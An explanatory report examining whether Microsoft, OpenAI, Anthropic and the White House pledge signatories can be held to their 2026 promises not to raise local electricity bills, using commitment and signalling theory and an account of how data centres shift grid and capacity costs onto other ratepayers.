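# Have AI companies kept their promises to local communities, and what does that say about their safety promises?

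## What have AI companies promised the places that host their data centres?

An AI data centre is one or more buildings housing the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Data centres use very large amounts of electricity, and many use water for cooling. Since January 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have promised that their data centres will not raise electricity bills for the Americans who live nearby. Some of the promises also cover water, jobs and local taxes. The frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have also made voluntary safety promises about how they will test models for dangerous abilities and when they will hold one back. The local promises are easier for outsiders to check, so they may be a useful starting point for judging how far to trust the safety promises.

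### Power and ownership

The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres using satellite images and permits. The smallest need under 50 megawatts (MW), about as much power as Albany, New York. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had a capacity of 1,246 MW by late November 2026. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

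These figures cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment raise the total for the 99 sites from 15.7 to 20.4 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 MW). By comparison, New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. Average consumption is usually 60 to 80% of capacity. The site figures are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

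Hyperscalers, the companies that build and run very large data centres, include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Google is also a frontier lab. OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on other companies' buildings, so the company whose models run at a site often does not own it. This is the case at the three largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks. Amazon owns the site at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, owns Colossus 2, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

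Anthropic is the clearest case of an AI company renting its computing from others. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the prospectus that the company gets its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and from SpaceX under deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Under a newer scheme called Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land and power and manage the building, while Anthropic leases the computing inside. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports from the same filing that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

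What a promise about "our data centers" is worth therefore depends on which sites a company counts as its own.

### Why the companies made promises

Between March and December 2025, the share of American voters who supported building data centres in their area fell from 51% to 36%, while opposition doubled from 26% to 52%, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. Residential electricity prices rose 6% on average during 2025. Data centres are a visible cause of that increase, but only one of several.

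Opposition costs developers money, because a town that refuses a permit can stop a project. SiliconANGLE's *Big tech companies sign Trump’s voluntary pledge to protect Americans* (2026) reports that companies had cancelled or postponed dozens of projects across several states by March 2026. Microsoft was open about wanting to avoid opposition. Its *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls it "both unfair and politically unrealistic" for such a profitable industry to ask the public to pay its added electricity costs.

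### Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft published that document on 13 January 2026. It makes five commitments to American communities where the company will "build, own, and operate" data centres, which excludes buildings it rents from others. The first is to "pay our way to ensure our datacenters don't increase your electricity prices". Microsoft will ask utilities and state commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it, but the commissions decide whether to approve those rates. It will also continue to pay for the transmission lines and substations that its expansion requires.

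Microsoft promised to improve water-use intensity by 40% by 2030 across all the data centres it owns. Intensity is the water used per unit of output, so total use can still rise if the company builds fast enough. Microsoft also promised to return more water than it withdraws, in the same water districts, through projects such as repairing leaks in city pipes and restoring wetlands, and to publish water use for each of its data centre regions in the country.

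Microsoft also promised to train local people for construction and operating jobs, partly through an agreement with North America's Building Trades Unions. It says data centres typically bring thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, but it does not commit to a number for any town. It promised not to ask municipalities to lower their property tax rates for it, but this promise does not cover other taxes. Its fifth commitment is to pay for AI training in schools and libraries and to support local nonprofits. Microsoft aimed to bring all this "to life in the first half of this year".

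OpenAI followed a week later, on 20 January, with a plan for Stargate, its programme to develop 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. In *Stargate Community* (2026), OpenAI committed to "paying our own way on energy" and promised every Stargate site its own plan, shaped by local concerns. Ways of meeting the energy commitment will vary, from dedicated power plants and batteries that the project pays for in full to cutting a site's consumption when the grid is under strain.

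OpenAI is relying on its partners to carry out much of what it has promised. In Wisconsin, Oracle and the developer Vantage are working with the local utility on new solar and battery capacity. In Michigan, the project that Oracle and Related Digital are developing will finance a battery. In Texas, SB Energy plans to build most of the power supply for a campus in Milam County. OpenAI also said that Microsoft's commitments apply to the campuses Microsoft builds for OpenAI.

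The rest of OpenAI's plan is less specific. OpenAI favours cooling systems that recirculate the same liquid and expects water use to be "a fraction of a community's overall water use", which sets no testable limit. Its only promise with a date was a training academy in Abilene, due in spring 2026. It made no promise about taxes. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) reported at the time that many details of both companies' plans were still unclear.

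Anthropic's pledge is the most specific of the three on electricity. *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (Plautz, 2026) reports that on 11 February the company promised to pay for "100% of the grid upgrades needed to interconnect our data centers", including the share that utilities would otherwise pass on to other customers. A big new buyer of electricity can also raise the market price for everyone, even if it pays for its own grid upgrades, so Anthropic said it would work to bring new generation online to match its needs. Until that generation is running, it said it would work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" the effect on prices. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI offered to estimate that effect and pay for it.

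Anthropic makes these commitments "directly" only for data centres that it develops with partners for its own work. Where it leases capacity in existing data centres, it is only "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices. This is a large exception because Anthropic rents so much capacity. It seems to cover Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site that opened in 2024, where Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user. It is less clear whether the exception covers New Carlisle, and the pledge doesn't list sites. Anthropic also forecast hundreds of permanent jobs and thousands in construction, and said it intended to use water-efficient cooling, but it set no targets or dates for either jobs or water. It repeated its electricity commitment in its share prospectus, where a misleading statement can bring legal liability.

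### The White House pledge

On 4 March 2026 President Trump gathered the industry behind a common text. The seven signatories, as listed in Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*, were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, the company now called SpaceXAI. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* takes its name from ratepayers, the people and businesses that pay a utility for electricity. Under it, companies agree to:

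- "build, bring, or buy" the new power supply they need, and pay its full cost;
- pay for all the new delivery infrastructure that their data centres require;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them "whether they use the electricity or not";
- hire and train local people;
- help to keep the grid reliable, for instance by lending their backup generators in a shortage where possible.

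The third item matters if the AI boom fades, because a utility may have built a power plant for a data centre that closes early or never opens, and other customers could then have to pay for the plant. The pledge contains no dates and nothing on water or taxes.

The White House's accompanying *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* goes further than the pledge itself. It has the companies "guarantee" that data centres' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. That is a promise about a result, while the pledge's five items are mostly promises to take particular actions, and a company could take all of them in a region where bills still went up. There are no penalties for breaking either. John Quigley, an energy policy specialist at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by SiliconANGLE, said it was up to the administration to show that the pledge was "more than just a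 stunt".

Anthropic did not sign the pledge. At the time, it was in open conflict with the administration over its refusal to let the Department of Defense use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic was still not on the White House's list of signatories on 23 November 2026. Its main computing suppliers had signed, so the pledge covers many of the buildings it rents from them. Fluidstack, which Anthropic's prospectus names as a provider of data centre development and operations, was not on the list either, so at sites it develops for Anthropic, the relevant promise is Anthropic's own.

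The administration widened the pledge on 23 July. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) put the new total at 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data centre developers. The count later passed 300 organisations, according to the White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*. Early critics had objected that technology companies cannot promise electricity prices because they do not set them. The administration replies on that page that everyone who does set them has now joined. This is an overstatement, because the four groups it lists are governors, technology companies, power suppliers and developers, and not the state commissions that approve rates. Many governors appoint their state's commissioners, but they do not decide rate cases themselves.

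The promises have not won the public over. Change Research found in April 2026 that local support had fallen to about a quarter of voters, with 65% opposed. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey from early March in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 48% were strongly opposed. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share who call data centres mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% in January to 50% in August. In response, New York's Democratic governor ordered a one-year ban on building large data centres, and Florida's Republican governor signed a law meant to stop utilities from passing data centre costs to households and small businesses.

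None of this is evidence that companies have broken their promises. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* found in June that most Americans say they do not know a lot about data centres, and no poll can measure how opinion would have moved without the pledges.

| | Microsoft (13 January) | OpenAI (20 January) | Anthropic (11 February) | White House pledge (4 March) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
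| **Electricity** | Rates that cover the full cost of serving its sites; pays for transmission and substation upgrades | "Paying our own way"; methods differ by site | All grid upgrades needed for connection; will estimate and cover effects on market prices | New supply and all required delivery upgrades; payment whether or not the power is used |
| **Water** | 40% better intensity; returns more than it withdraws; regional data | Low-water cooling; no figure | Water-efficient cooling; no figure | Nothing |
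| **Jobs** | Local training; no number | Local academies; no number | Forecast of hundreds permanent, thousands in construction | Local hiring and training; no number |
| **Taxes** | No requests for lower local property tax rates | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Sites** | US sites it builds, owns and operates, with no exception for older ones | All Stargate sites, most of them with partners as builders | Sites developed with partners for its own use; no firm promise for leased capacity in existing sites | Mainly new demand, wherever signatories build |
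| **By when** | Start in first half of 2026; water intensity by 2030 | First academy in spring 2026; otherwise no date | No date | No date |

### From local promises to safety promises

Several of these companies also publish a safety framework, which is the company's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and what it will do if a model has them. It might tighten security, limit who can use the model, or decide not to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, each have a framework. Apart from some recent legal duties, the company decides what goes into its framework and can rewrite it later. Most of the testing happens inside the company, and the disaster that a framework is meant to prevent may never happen, even without the framework.

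Local pledges are more ordinary than safety promises and easier to check. A substation has a price that somebody has to pay, and utilities file their proposed rates with public commissions. Towns know whom they have hired to run the waterworks and how much water they pump. Some of the deadlines have already passed. If a company pays up when a local promise becomes expensive, that is some reason to believe its other promises, including those about safety, whereas looking for an exception in the wording is some reason to doubt them.

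It is debatable how much these pledges reveal about AI companies' safety promises. The staff who negotiate power contracts are rarely the staff who test models. A county can punish a broken promise by refusing the next permit, but few outsiders have comparable power over a model's release. Often the data centre's landlord, not the AI lab, has to fulfil the pledge. All four pledges are also less than a year old, so it is too early to judge them on many points. But they are concrete, near-term and at least partly measurable, unlike most safety promises, so they may help show how far a company's voluntary commitments can be trusted.

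## How can an outsider tell whether a pledge has been kept?

A pledge is testable if someone outside the company could say in advance what evidence would show a breach. For that, the wording has to settle five points:

- whom the pledge binds, including which sites count and whether landlords and contractors share the duty;
- what quantity the company will deliver, in dollars, megawatts, gallons or jobs;
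- the baseline, meaning the situation to compare the result with;
- the date by which the company will deliver;
- whose evidence decides the matter.

Few pledges settle all five, and some gaps do little harm. A promise to pay a monthly charge needs no deadline, because a new bill arrives every month. A missing baseline does more harm. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives an example from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 the agency running the plan announced larger allotments for countries with sound policies and smaller ones for the rest. It had not worked out what each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had raised or cut any country's allotment.

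Promises of effort are similarly hard to check. Schelling's example is a government that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". Exports depend on many things besides the government's effort, so trade figures can't show whether it tried. The equivalent phrases in data centre pledges are "work to", "aim to" and "explore".

### Six verdicts

- Kept: the promise has fallen due, and evidence that the company does not control shows that it delivered in full, at every site the pledge covers.
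- Partly kept: the promise has fallen due, and the same kind of evidence shows that the company delivered a substantial part of it, such as most of the money or most of the sites.
- Broken: the promise has fallen due and the company delivered little or nothing, or the company did something that the pledge ruled out.
- Quietly changed: the company narrowed, weakened or deleted the promise without announcing the change.
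- Too early to judge: the promise is testable but has not fallen due, often because the site is not yet running.
- Untestable: no evidence within an outsider's reach could show a breach, either because the wording is too loose or because the company holds all the records.

A pledge does not count as "kept" just because the company says it kept it, or because the pledge was vague and time has passed without complaints. Rating a pledge "untestable" does not accuse the company of breaking it, since the company may be doing everything it said it would.

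Pledges that are quietly changed need a separate verdict, because otherwise a company could avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Schelling observed that a party retreating from a commitment looks for an excuse, preferably "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". Outsiders can guard against this by saving a dated copy of the first version. The original wording is still the test even if the company announces the change openly.

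Scoring companies on whether they kept their pledges depends heavily on what they choose to disclose. This was true of a study that graded companies on the AI commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

### Anthropic's electricity pledge, promise by promise

Anthropic's February 2026 pledge contains at least five promises about electricity, and outsiders could check some much more fully than others.

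| Promise | What an outsider could check | What the wording leaves open | Testable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for "100% of the grid upgrades needed to interconnect our data centers" | What the utility spent on upgrades and what it charged Anthropic, where regulators publish the figures | Which upgrades count when other customers use them too; which sites are "ours" | Mostly |
| "Work to bring" new generation online to match its needs | Whether new plants exist and who paid for them | The date; whether supply must match demand over a year or hour by hour; whether trying is enough | Hardly |
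| "Estimate and cover" effects on prices until then | Whether anyone has published an estimate and whether a utility has received money | The method, the experts and the date | Partly |
| Invest in systems that cut power use at peak demand | Whether a site's consumption falls at the peak | The size of the investment or of the cut | Hardly |
| Explore ways to address the price effects of leased capacity | Nothing | Everything | No |

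The first promise is strong because it sets a round number, 100% of the cost, so a company that pays 93% has plainly fallen short. Schelling argued that round numbers and principles make a commitment easier to hold, whereas a negotiator can hardly stand firm on $2.07½ an hour, because $2.02¼ would seem just as reasonable.

Anthropic's pledge still leaves room for argument about which upgrades are "needed to interconnect" a data centre. A substation at the data centre's gate clearly qualifies, but a regional power line may not if the utility builds it sooner because of the data centre and other customers also use it. Under a but-for standard, the company would pay for any upgrade that nobody would have built without its data centre, including shared ones. Anthropic promises to cover the share that consumers would otherwise pay, which is close to that standard but does not adopt it. The company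 will also pay through its monthly electricity charges, not in a lump sum. Utilities often recover the cost of a substation over decades, so after one year an outsider could confirm only that Anthropic was up to date with its payments.

A pledge to "work to bring" something is different, because a company that tried and failed would still have kept it. Anthropic has narrowed the pledge somewhat. ARY News' *Anthropic to shoulder some costs* reports that the company said it would add new generation rather than buy credits or contract for existing capacity, so an outsider could at least object if it counted credits. There are also signs that the company is working on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports from an amended securities filing of 2 November that Anthropic will pay for fuel at some planned sites with their own gas generation.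 But the planned plants don't supply any power yet, and the pledge sets no deadline for them to start.

The promise to "estimate and cover" price effects makes up for some of this. If Anthropic honours it, every month without new generation costs the company money, which gives it a reason to do more than try. But the amount it pays depends on an estimate by experts not named in the pledge.

Each of the five promises raises the question of which sites it covers. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the environmental group Better Data Center Project, analyses and maps the company's computing commitments, which helps to show where the company's models will run but not which of those sites the pledge covers.

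### The bill that nobody can observe

Households cannot check the promise "Our data centres will not raise your bill" from their bills alone. The promise compares what they pay with what they would have paid if the data centres did not exist, and no bill shows that second amount.

Suppose a household's monthly bill rises from $150 before a data centre opens to $165 two years later. The company has kept its word if fuel costs and storm repairs would have raised the bill to $165 anyway. If they would have raised it only to $157, the data centre has added $8 a month. The household can't tell from the bill which of these happened, because it is $165 either way.

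An outsider can't tell whether a pledge has been kept just by comparing prices before and after. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, quotes a Bloomberg analysis which found that wholesale electricity in areas near data centres cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier. That is a good reason to investigate data centres, but the figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed electricity prices in those five years. A rising bill won't prove a breach in future either. A July Associated Press report cites an estimate by the consulting firm ICF that growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030, so a company whose neighbours saw a 20% rise could reply that much of the country had seen the same.

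To estimate what electricity bills would have been without the data centre, an analyst has to model which power plants would have run, which new ones would have been built anyway, and how regulators would have divided the cost. Competent analysts can disagree about each step.

The White House pledge also does not specify which data centres to exclude from the baseline. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, quoted Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins University on two possible readings when the companies signed in March 2026. Under the first, customers should end up where they would have been "but-for the data center revolution". The second exempts existing data centres, so the baseline includes them. A company could therefore satisfy the second reading but not the first.

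When people can't observe a result, Schelling suggested writing the bargain in terms of something they can observe, even if it isn't quite what they want. For example, an employer can't measure a salesman's effort, so it pays him a commission on sales. A pledge to pay for grid upgrades is a similar substitute for a promise about bills. An outsider can check it far more easily, but it leaves out the effect on market prices. Residents may therefore have to choose between a pledge they can check and one that covers their bills.

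### Why would a company keep a promise that nobody enforces?

A promise is a credible commitment if others can believe it because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Schelling's basic example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has little reason to take his word for it. But if the man shows the seller an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, his claim becomes true. He gains by giving up some of his freedom. Schelling treats a corporation's "right" to be sued as an asset for the same reason, because without it nobody would lend the corporation money or sign a contract with it.

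Most local pledges give residents no right to enforce them in court. Anthropic's share prospectus comes closest, but the law on misleading prospectuses protects investors, not ratepayers. Residents must therefore rely on the company's concern for its reputation, which Schelling thought could bind a party only if both the promise and the outcome are public. If he is right, a pledge will have little force when the electricity contract is confidential, even if the company publicized the pledge widely.

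The theory of cheap talk is more pessimistic. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the term for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. They ask whether the speaker would want the message believed only if it were true, and whether the speaker, once believed, would have a reason to act on it. "I'm going to the Italian place", said to a friend who wants to have dinner together, meets both conditions. But a company that makes a pledge before a town votes on a permit wants the town to believe the pledge whether or not it intends to pay, and once it has an irrevocable permit, paying only costs it money. On this theory, residents should give the pledge almost no weight. Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. That may be true of executives too, but those who make a promise about electricity may leave the company while the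 promise is still in force.

Costly signals can carry more information. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes a job market in which employers pay 2 to workers they believe are productive and 1 to the rest. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 only to workers with at least, for example, 1.5 units. A more productive worker who gets that much education nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it. A less productive worker would net only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they don't get it. Employers can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even if it teaches them nothing, because it costs the less productive workers more.

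An unreliable company can sign a voluntary pledge that carries no penalties as easily as a reliable one can. By Spence's reasoning, signing the White House pledge therefore revealed very little about the organisations that joined it. Paying for a substation in advance reveals more, because a company that may soon leave gets less use out of the substation.

Companies can also make a pledge more credible by accepting a penalty for breaking it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, studied how national leaders signal their intentions. They can sink costs now, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making commitments that their own public will punish them for abandoning. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do not always fit the model. A company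 ties its hands when it signs a contract with a large exit fee, but a press release alone does this only as far as voters, customers or regulators are willing to punish the company for going back on it.

The exit fee works much like posted collateral, which economists call a hostage. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) sets out the condition for it to bind. Suppose a utility is deciding whether to build a power line for a data centre company that may later find it profitable to leave. If the company gets *R* by staying and a larger amount, *T*, by leaving, the utility should expect it to leave and should not build. A deposit of *K*, which the company forfeits if it leaves, makes staying more profitable as long as *K* > *T* − *R*. If leaving would save the company $40 million, a $50 million deposit is enough to keep it there. A $30 million deposit is not, though it would still cover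 part of other customers' losses. A minimum bill, which the company owes whether or not it uses the power, has a similar effect. A pledge without either is most likely to fail when demand for AI drops, which is also when other customers most need it.

The prediction is more hopeful when a firm deals with its customers repeatedly. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume that no court will enforce a firm's promises and that its managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. The firm still keeps its word if the future profit it would lose by cheating, discounted to today's value, exceeds the one-time gain. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of $1 million a year forever is worth $20 million now, so the firm would turn down any gain from cheating below that. Even if every customer hears about the cheating, the firm has nothing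 to lose unless it expects to earn more than its costs on future sales.

AI companies that want many more sites have something to lose by treating a town badly, if the next town hears about it and has the power to refuse them. That incentive weakens as a company nears the end of its building programme. Schelling also thought that parties could build trust through small bargains before attempting a large one. Using local pledges to judge safety pledges rests on roughly the same hope.

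### Pledges as a standard for others

All these theories concern what the promiser stands to lose. A defender of voluntary pledges could object that they overlook what other people do with a promise once it is public. Schelling borrows the journalist Walter Lippmann's image of a plate-glass window, which helps to protect a jewellery shop because anyone can break it, but not quietly. In the same way, a consumer advocate can quote a company's pledge when the company asks a state commission for cheaper terms, and a legislator can turn the pledge into a bill.

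Patel (2026) reports in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* that Congress was moving to write protections for electricity customers into law in the same week in July that the administration widened its pledge. State regulators and consumer advocates had also been growing more concerned about protecting customers, so it is hard to say how much the pledge contributed to this effort. Nick Zenkin, an analyst quoted by Latitude Media, noted that state commissions could put the pledge's terms into their tariffs but that "nothing in the pledge requires them to". Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, complains in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not* (2026) that regulators, utilities and data centre companies have already let many such opportunities pass.

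The objection is right that a pledge can matter without being enforceable, but it matters through people who have some power of their own, and they need specific wording. An advocate can hold Anthropic to paying "100%" of an upgrade's cost much more easily than to a pledge worded as "work to bring."

A company can also keep a pledge that changed nothing. Brian Janous, formerly Microsoft's head of energy, told his followers that companies' promises to pay their own way were "meaningless because data centers have been paying their own way from day one". Zenkin made a similar but milder point, that many utilities already have large-load tariffs (special prices and contract terms for very large electricity users) with most of the features that the White House pledge describes. A payment that no tariff or contract already required would be better evidence that a pledge had changed a company's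 conduct.

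## How does a data centre raise other people's electricity bills?

Whether Brian Janous is right that data centres have always paid their own way depends on which costs count as theirs. A data centre can pay every bill it receives and still raise other people's bills. The utility may spread the costs of connecting it, and of bigger upgrades that others also use, across all customers. Its demand may push up the market price of power. It may also close before it has paid for what the utility built.

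A household's bill covers delivery (the wires) and supply (the power itself). Sherman (2026), in *Data centers and your electric bills*, argues on behalf of an Illinois consumer group that data centres are raising both. State commissions set delivery charges, and in many states supply charges too. They add the utility's running costs to a percentage return on the value of its plant and wires, then divide the total among groups of customers (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*). Any part of the cost of serving a data centre that it doesn't pay usually ends up on other customers' bills.

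### Equipment that only the data centre uses

A large data centre typically needs its own substation to take power from high-voltage lines. Nobody else uses the substation, so there is little dispute that the data centre company should pay for it. The simplest arrangement is to pay in advance. In the podcast *How will data centers pay for power?*, Travis Kavulla, a former chairman of Montana's utility commission, calls this the most direct protection for existing customers. Utilities resist it because they profit by earning a return on what they invest, and they earn nothing on a substation that somebody else bought.

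If the utility pays instead, it can add the cost to everyone's rates. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis which found that utilities in seven states charged ratepayers $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects needed to connect data centres. The seven are among the 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania, where PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the power markets. Large data centres rarely add to the cost of neighbourhood poles and wires because they connect directly to the high-voltage system, according to RAP, a group that advises energy regulators.

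### Shared upgrades and the but-for standard

Many upgrades also serve other people. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026) that a new substation may benefit other customers, now or later. An existing line may have room for a data centre today, but others will need that room as demand grows. Grid operators have generally avoided working out who benefits by charging all users a standard amount per unit of electricity.

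Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School says in Volts' *Who is paying for all that data center* that there is "no objective method" for dividing such costs. Existing formulas can also favour new customers, because many rely on past consumption and a data centre that doesn't exist yet has none.

Fengqi You of Cornell University made that last point about a study he published with Cheng Feng in November 2026. They examined four large American grids and estimated that data centre growth required $8.25 billion of infrastructure spending in 2025. Data centres paid 38% of it and residents paid most of the other $5.13 billion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). People in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help to pay for upgrades linked to data centres in Virginia. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that lower-income, rural households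 bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

The but-for standard avoids these formulas by charging the data centre the full cost of any upgrade the utility would not have built without it, even if other customers also use the upgrade.

Suppose a utility builds a $200 million power line that serves a data centre and a million households, and recovering the cost takes $20 million a year (these numbers are invented). If the data centre pays a quarter, or $5 million, the households pay the other $15 million, which is $15 each per year. That adds only $1.25 to a monthly bill, but ten such lines would add $12.50. Under the but-for standard, the data centre would pay the full $20 million and the households would pay nothing.

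The standard is harder to apply when the utility would have built the line eventually. If it had planned the line for 2035 and the data centre brings it forward to 2028, under a strict reading the data centre pays only for having it built seven years early. The standard is also harder to apply when the existing line has room for either of two data centres but not both. Each operator can truthfully say that the upgrade would have been unnecessary without the other's data centre, and the regulator still has to divide the cost.

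The effect on other people's bills also depends on what the utility says it would have built without the data centre. Rivera Rivota and colleagues describe a report which argues that utilities often label major new lines as reliability upgrades, and so charge all customers for them. The same report found that many data centres buy power under confidential contracts, often at deep discounts to standard rates. If the discounted price is below the cost of serving the data centre, other customers may have to make up the difference. Consumer advocates often cannot see the contracts to check whether this happens.

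### Higher market prices

Even a perfect but-for rule for grid upgrades does not cover a data centre's effect on the market price of power. In a competitive wholesale market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first, then more expensive ones until it has met demand. The most expensive plant it needs sets the price that all of them are paid. A new data centre can make the operator call on a more expensive plant, and then everyone buying in that market pays more.

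Some grid operators also run a capacity market, which pays power plants to be available at peak demand. PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27, according to Sherman. The trade publication Utility Dive (2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of PJM's last four capacity auctions to existing and forecast data centres.

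A data centre can pay its own bill in full and still raise other people's bills. Suppose, in another invented example, that a new 500 MW data centre raises the capacity price from $100 to $150 per megawatt-day, and that other customers need 10,000 MW. Those customers now pay an extra $50 × 10,000 × 365, or about $182 million a year, to the owners of power plants. The data centre pays $150 × 500 × 365, or about $27 million a year, for its own capacity and owes nothing more.

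In Chicago, the standard supply rate also rose by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, adding roughly $100 to $200 a year to most household bills, according to RAP. The local utility attributed the increase mainly to PJM's capacity auction. Data centres were only part of the cause, because PJM had also been slow to connect new power plants and had rushed changes to its market rules.

A town cannot avoid this cost by refusing a permit. PJM's auctions cover many states, so the town's residents would pay the same capacity price if the data centre went to another town on the same grid.

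### Plants that the data centre never pays off

New power plants and lines can last 40 to 50 years. If a utility builds them for a data centre that closes after ten, the remaining customers may have to pay off the balance. The same could happen if the data centre never opens. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that up to half of the large data centre capacity announced for 2026 might not materialise.

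In PJM, demand forecasts alone can raise bills, because the auctions usually buy capacity years ahead. Data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction, according to the market monitor's figures in Utility Dive. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centres that had not yet been built. If some of them never open, customers will still have paid the higher price, a risk that Knowledge Problem's *You Can't Just Plug in a Data Center* describes.

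### Should a buyer answer for the market price?

Borenstein argues that making data centres pay for their own electricity, as politicians often propose, would not lower the market price, because the data centres would still use the same amount of power and supply would not grow.

He also doubts that a buyer should have to compensate other buyers at all. Exports of liquefied natural gas can raise gas prices for Americans, but nobody has seriously proposed that exporters cover the difference. Nobody has asked companies that drill for shale gas to repay older producers for driving prices down, either. Electric cars and heat pumps could also raise electricity prices, but their owners aren't asked to compensate other customers. In each case, a change in supply or demand moves money between buyers and sellers, which economists usually regard as part of how a market works.

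Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimate that data centres moved $12.6 billion from electricity buyers to generators between 2021 and the third quarter of 2025. More than half of this was in areas without competitive wholesale markets, where they expect regulation to return the money to ratepayers eventually, but generators in competitive markets keep what they received.

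One reply to Borenstein is that electricity supply currently responds too slowly to high prices. Normally, high prices encourage companies to build power plants, and the new supply then brings prices down. But PJM expects peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, and *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, finds that obstacles outside the market are preventing new plants from coming online fast enough. Customers may therefore pay high prices for years without getting the extra supply. Borenstein accepts that the speed and size of AI's demand may make this case different.

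A stronger reply is that the companies made promises. Gas exporters never guaranteed anyone's heating bill, but technology companies give that kind of guarantee for electricity in the White House proclamation, and Anthropic promised to cover its effect on prices. Even if buyers have no general duty to compensate each other, it is reasonable to expect a company to do so after it has said it would.

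The most direct way to prevent the price effect is for data centres to "bring your own new capacity". In the invented capacity example, if the data centre added 500 MW of dependable new supply by the time it opened, the market would be about as tight as before and most of the $182 million increase should disappear. This is difficult to do in practice:

- The supply has to be new. Legal Planet's *Making the Most of Data Centers* (2025) warns that a data centre can contract with an existing power plant and take it away from the grid, which leaves less for everyone else.
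- It has to arrive on time. New gas turbines take about six years to arrive, according to Reuters reporting summarised by Bot Mutiny, so some developers are buying second-hand ones.
- It has to be available when supply is short. Borenstein notes that data centres' extra demand has little effect on prices in the great majority of hours, so a plant that is idle in the remaining few does not solve the problem.
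- It has to be legal. The journal American Affairs reports that most states do not allow the AI industry to supply its own power.

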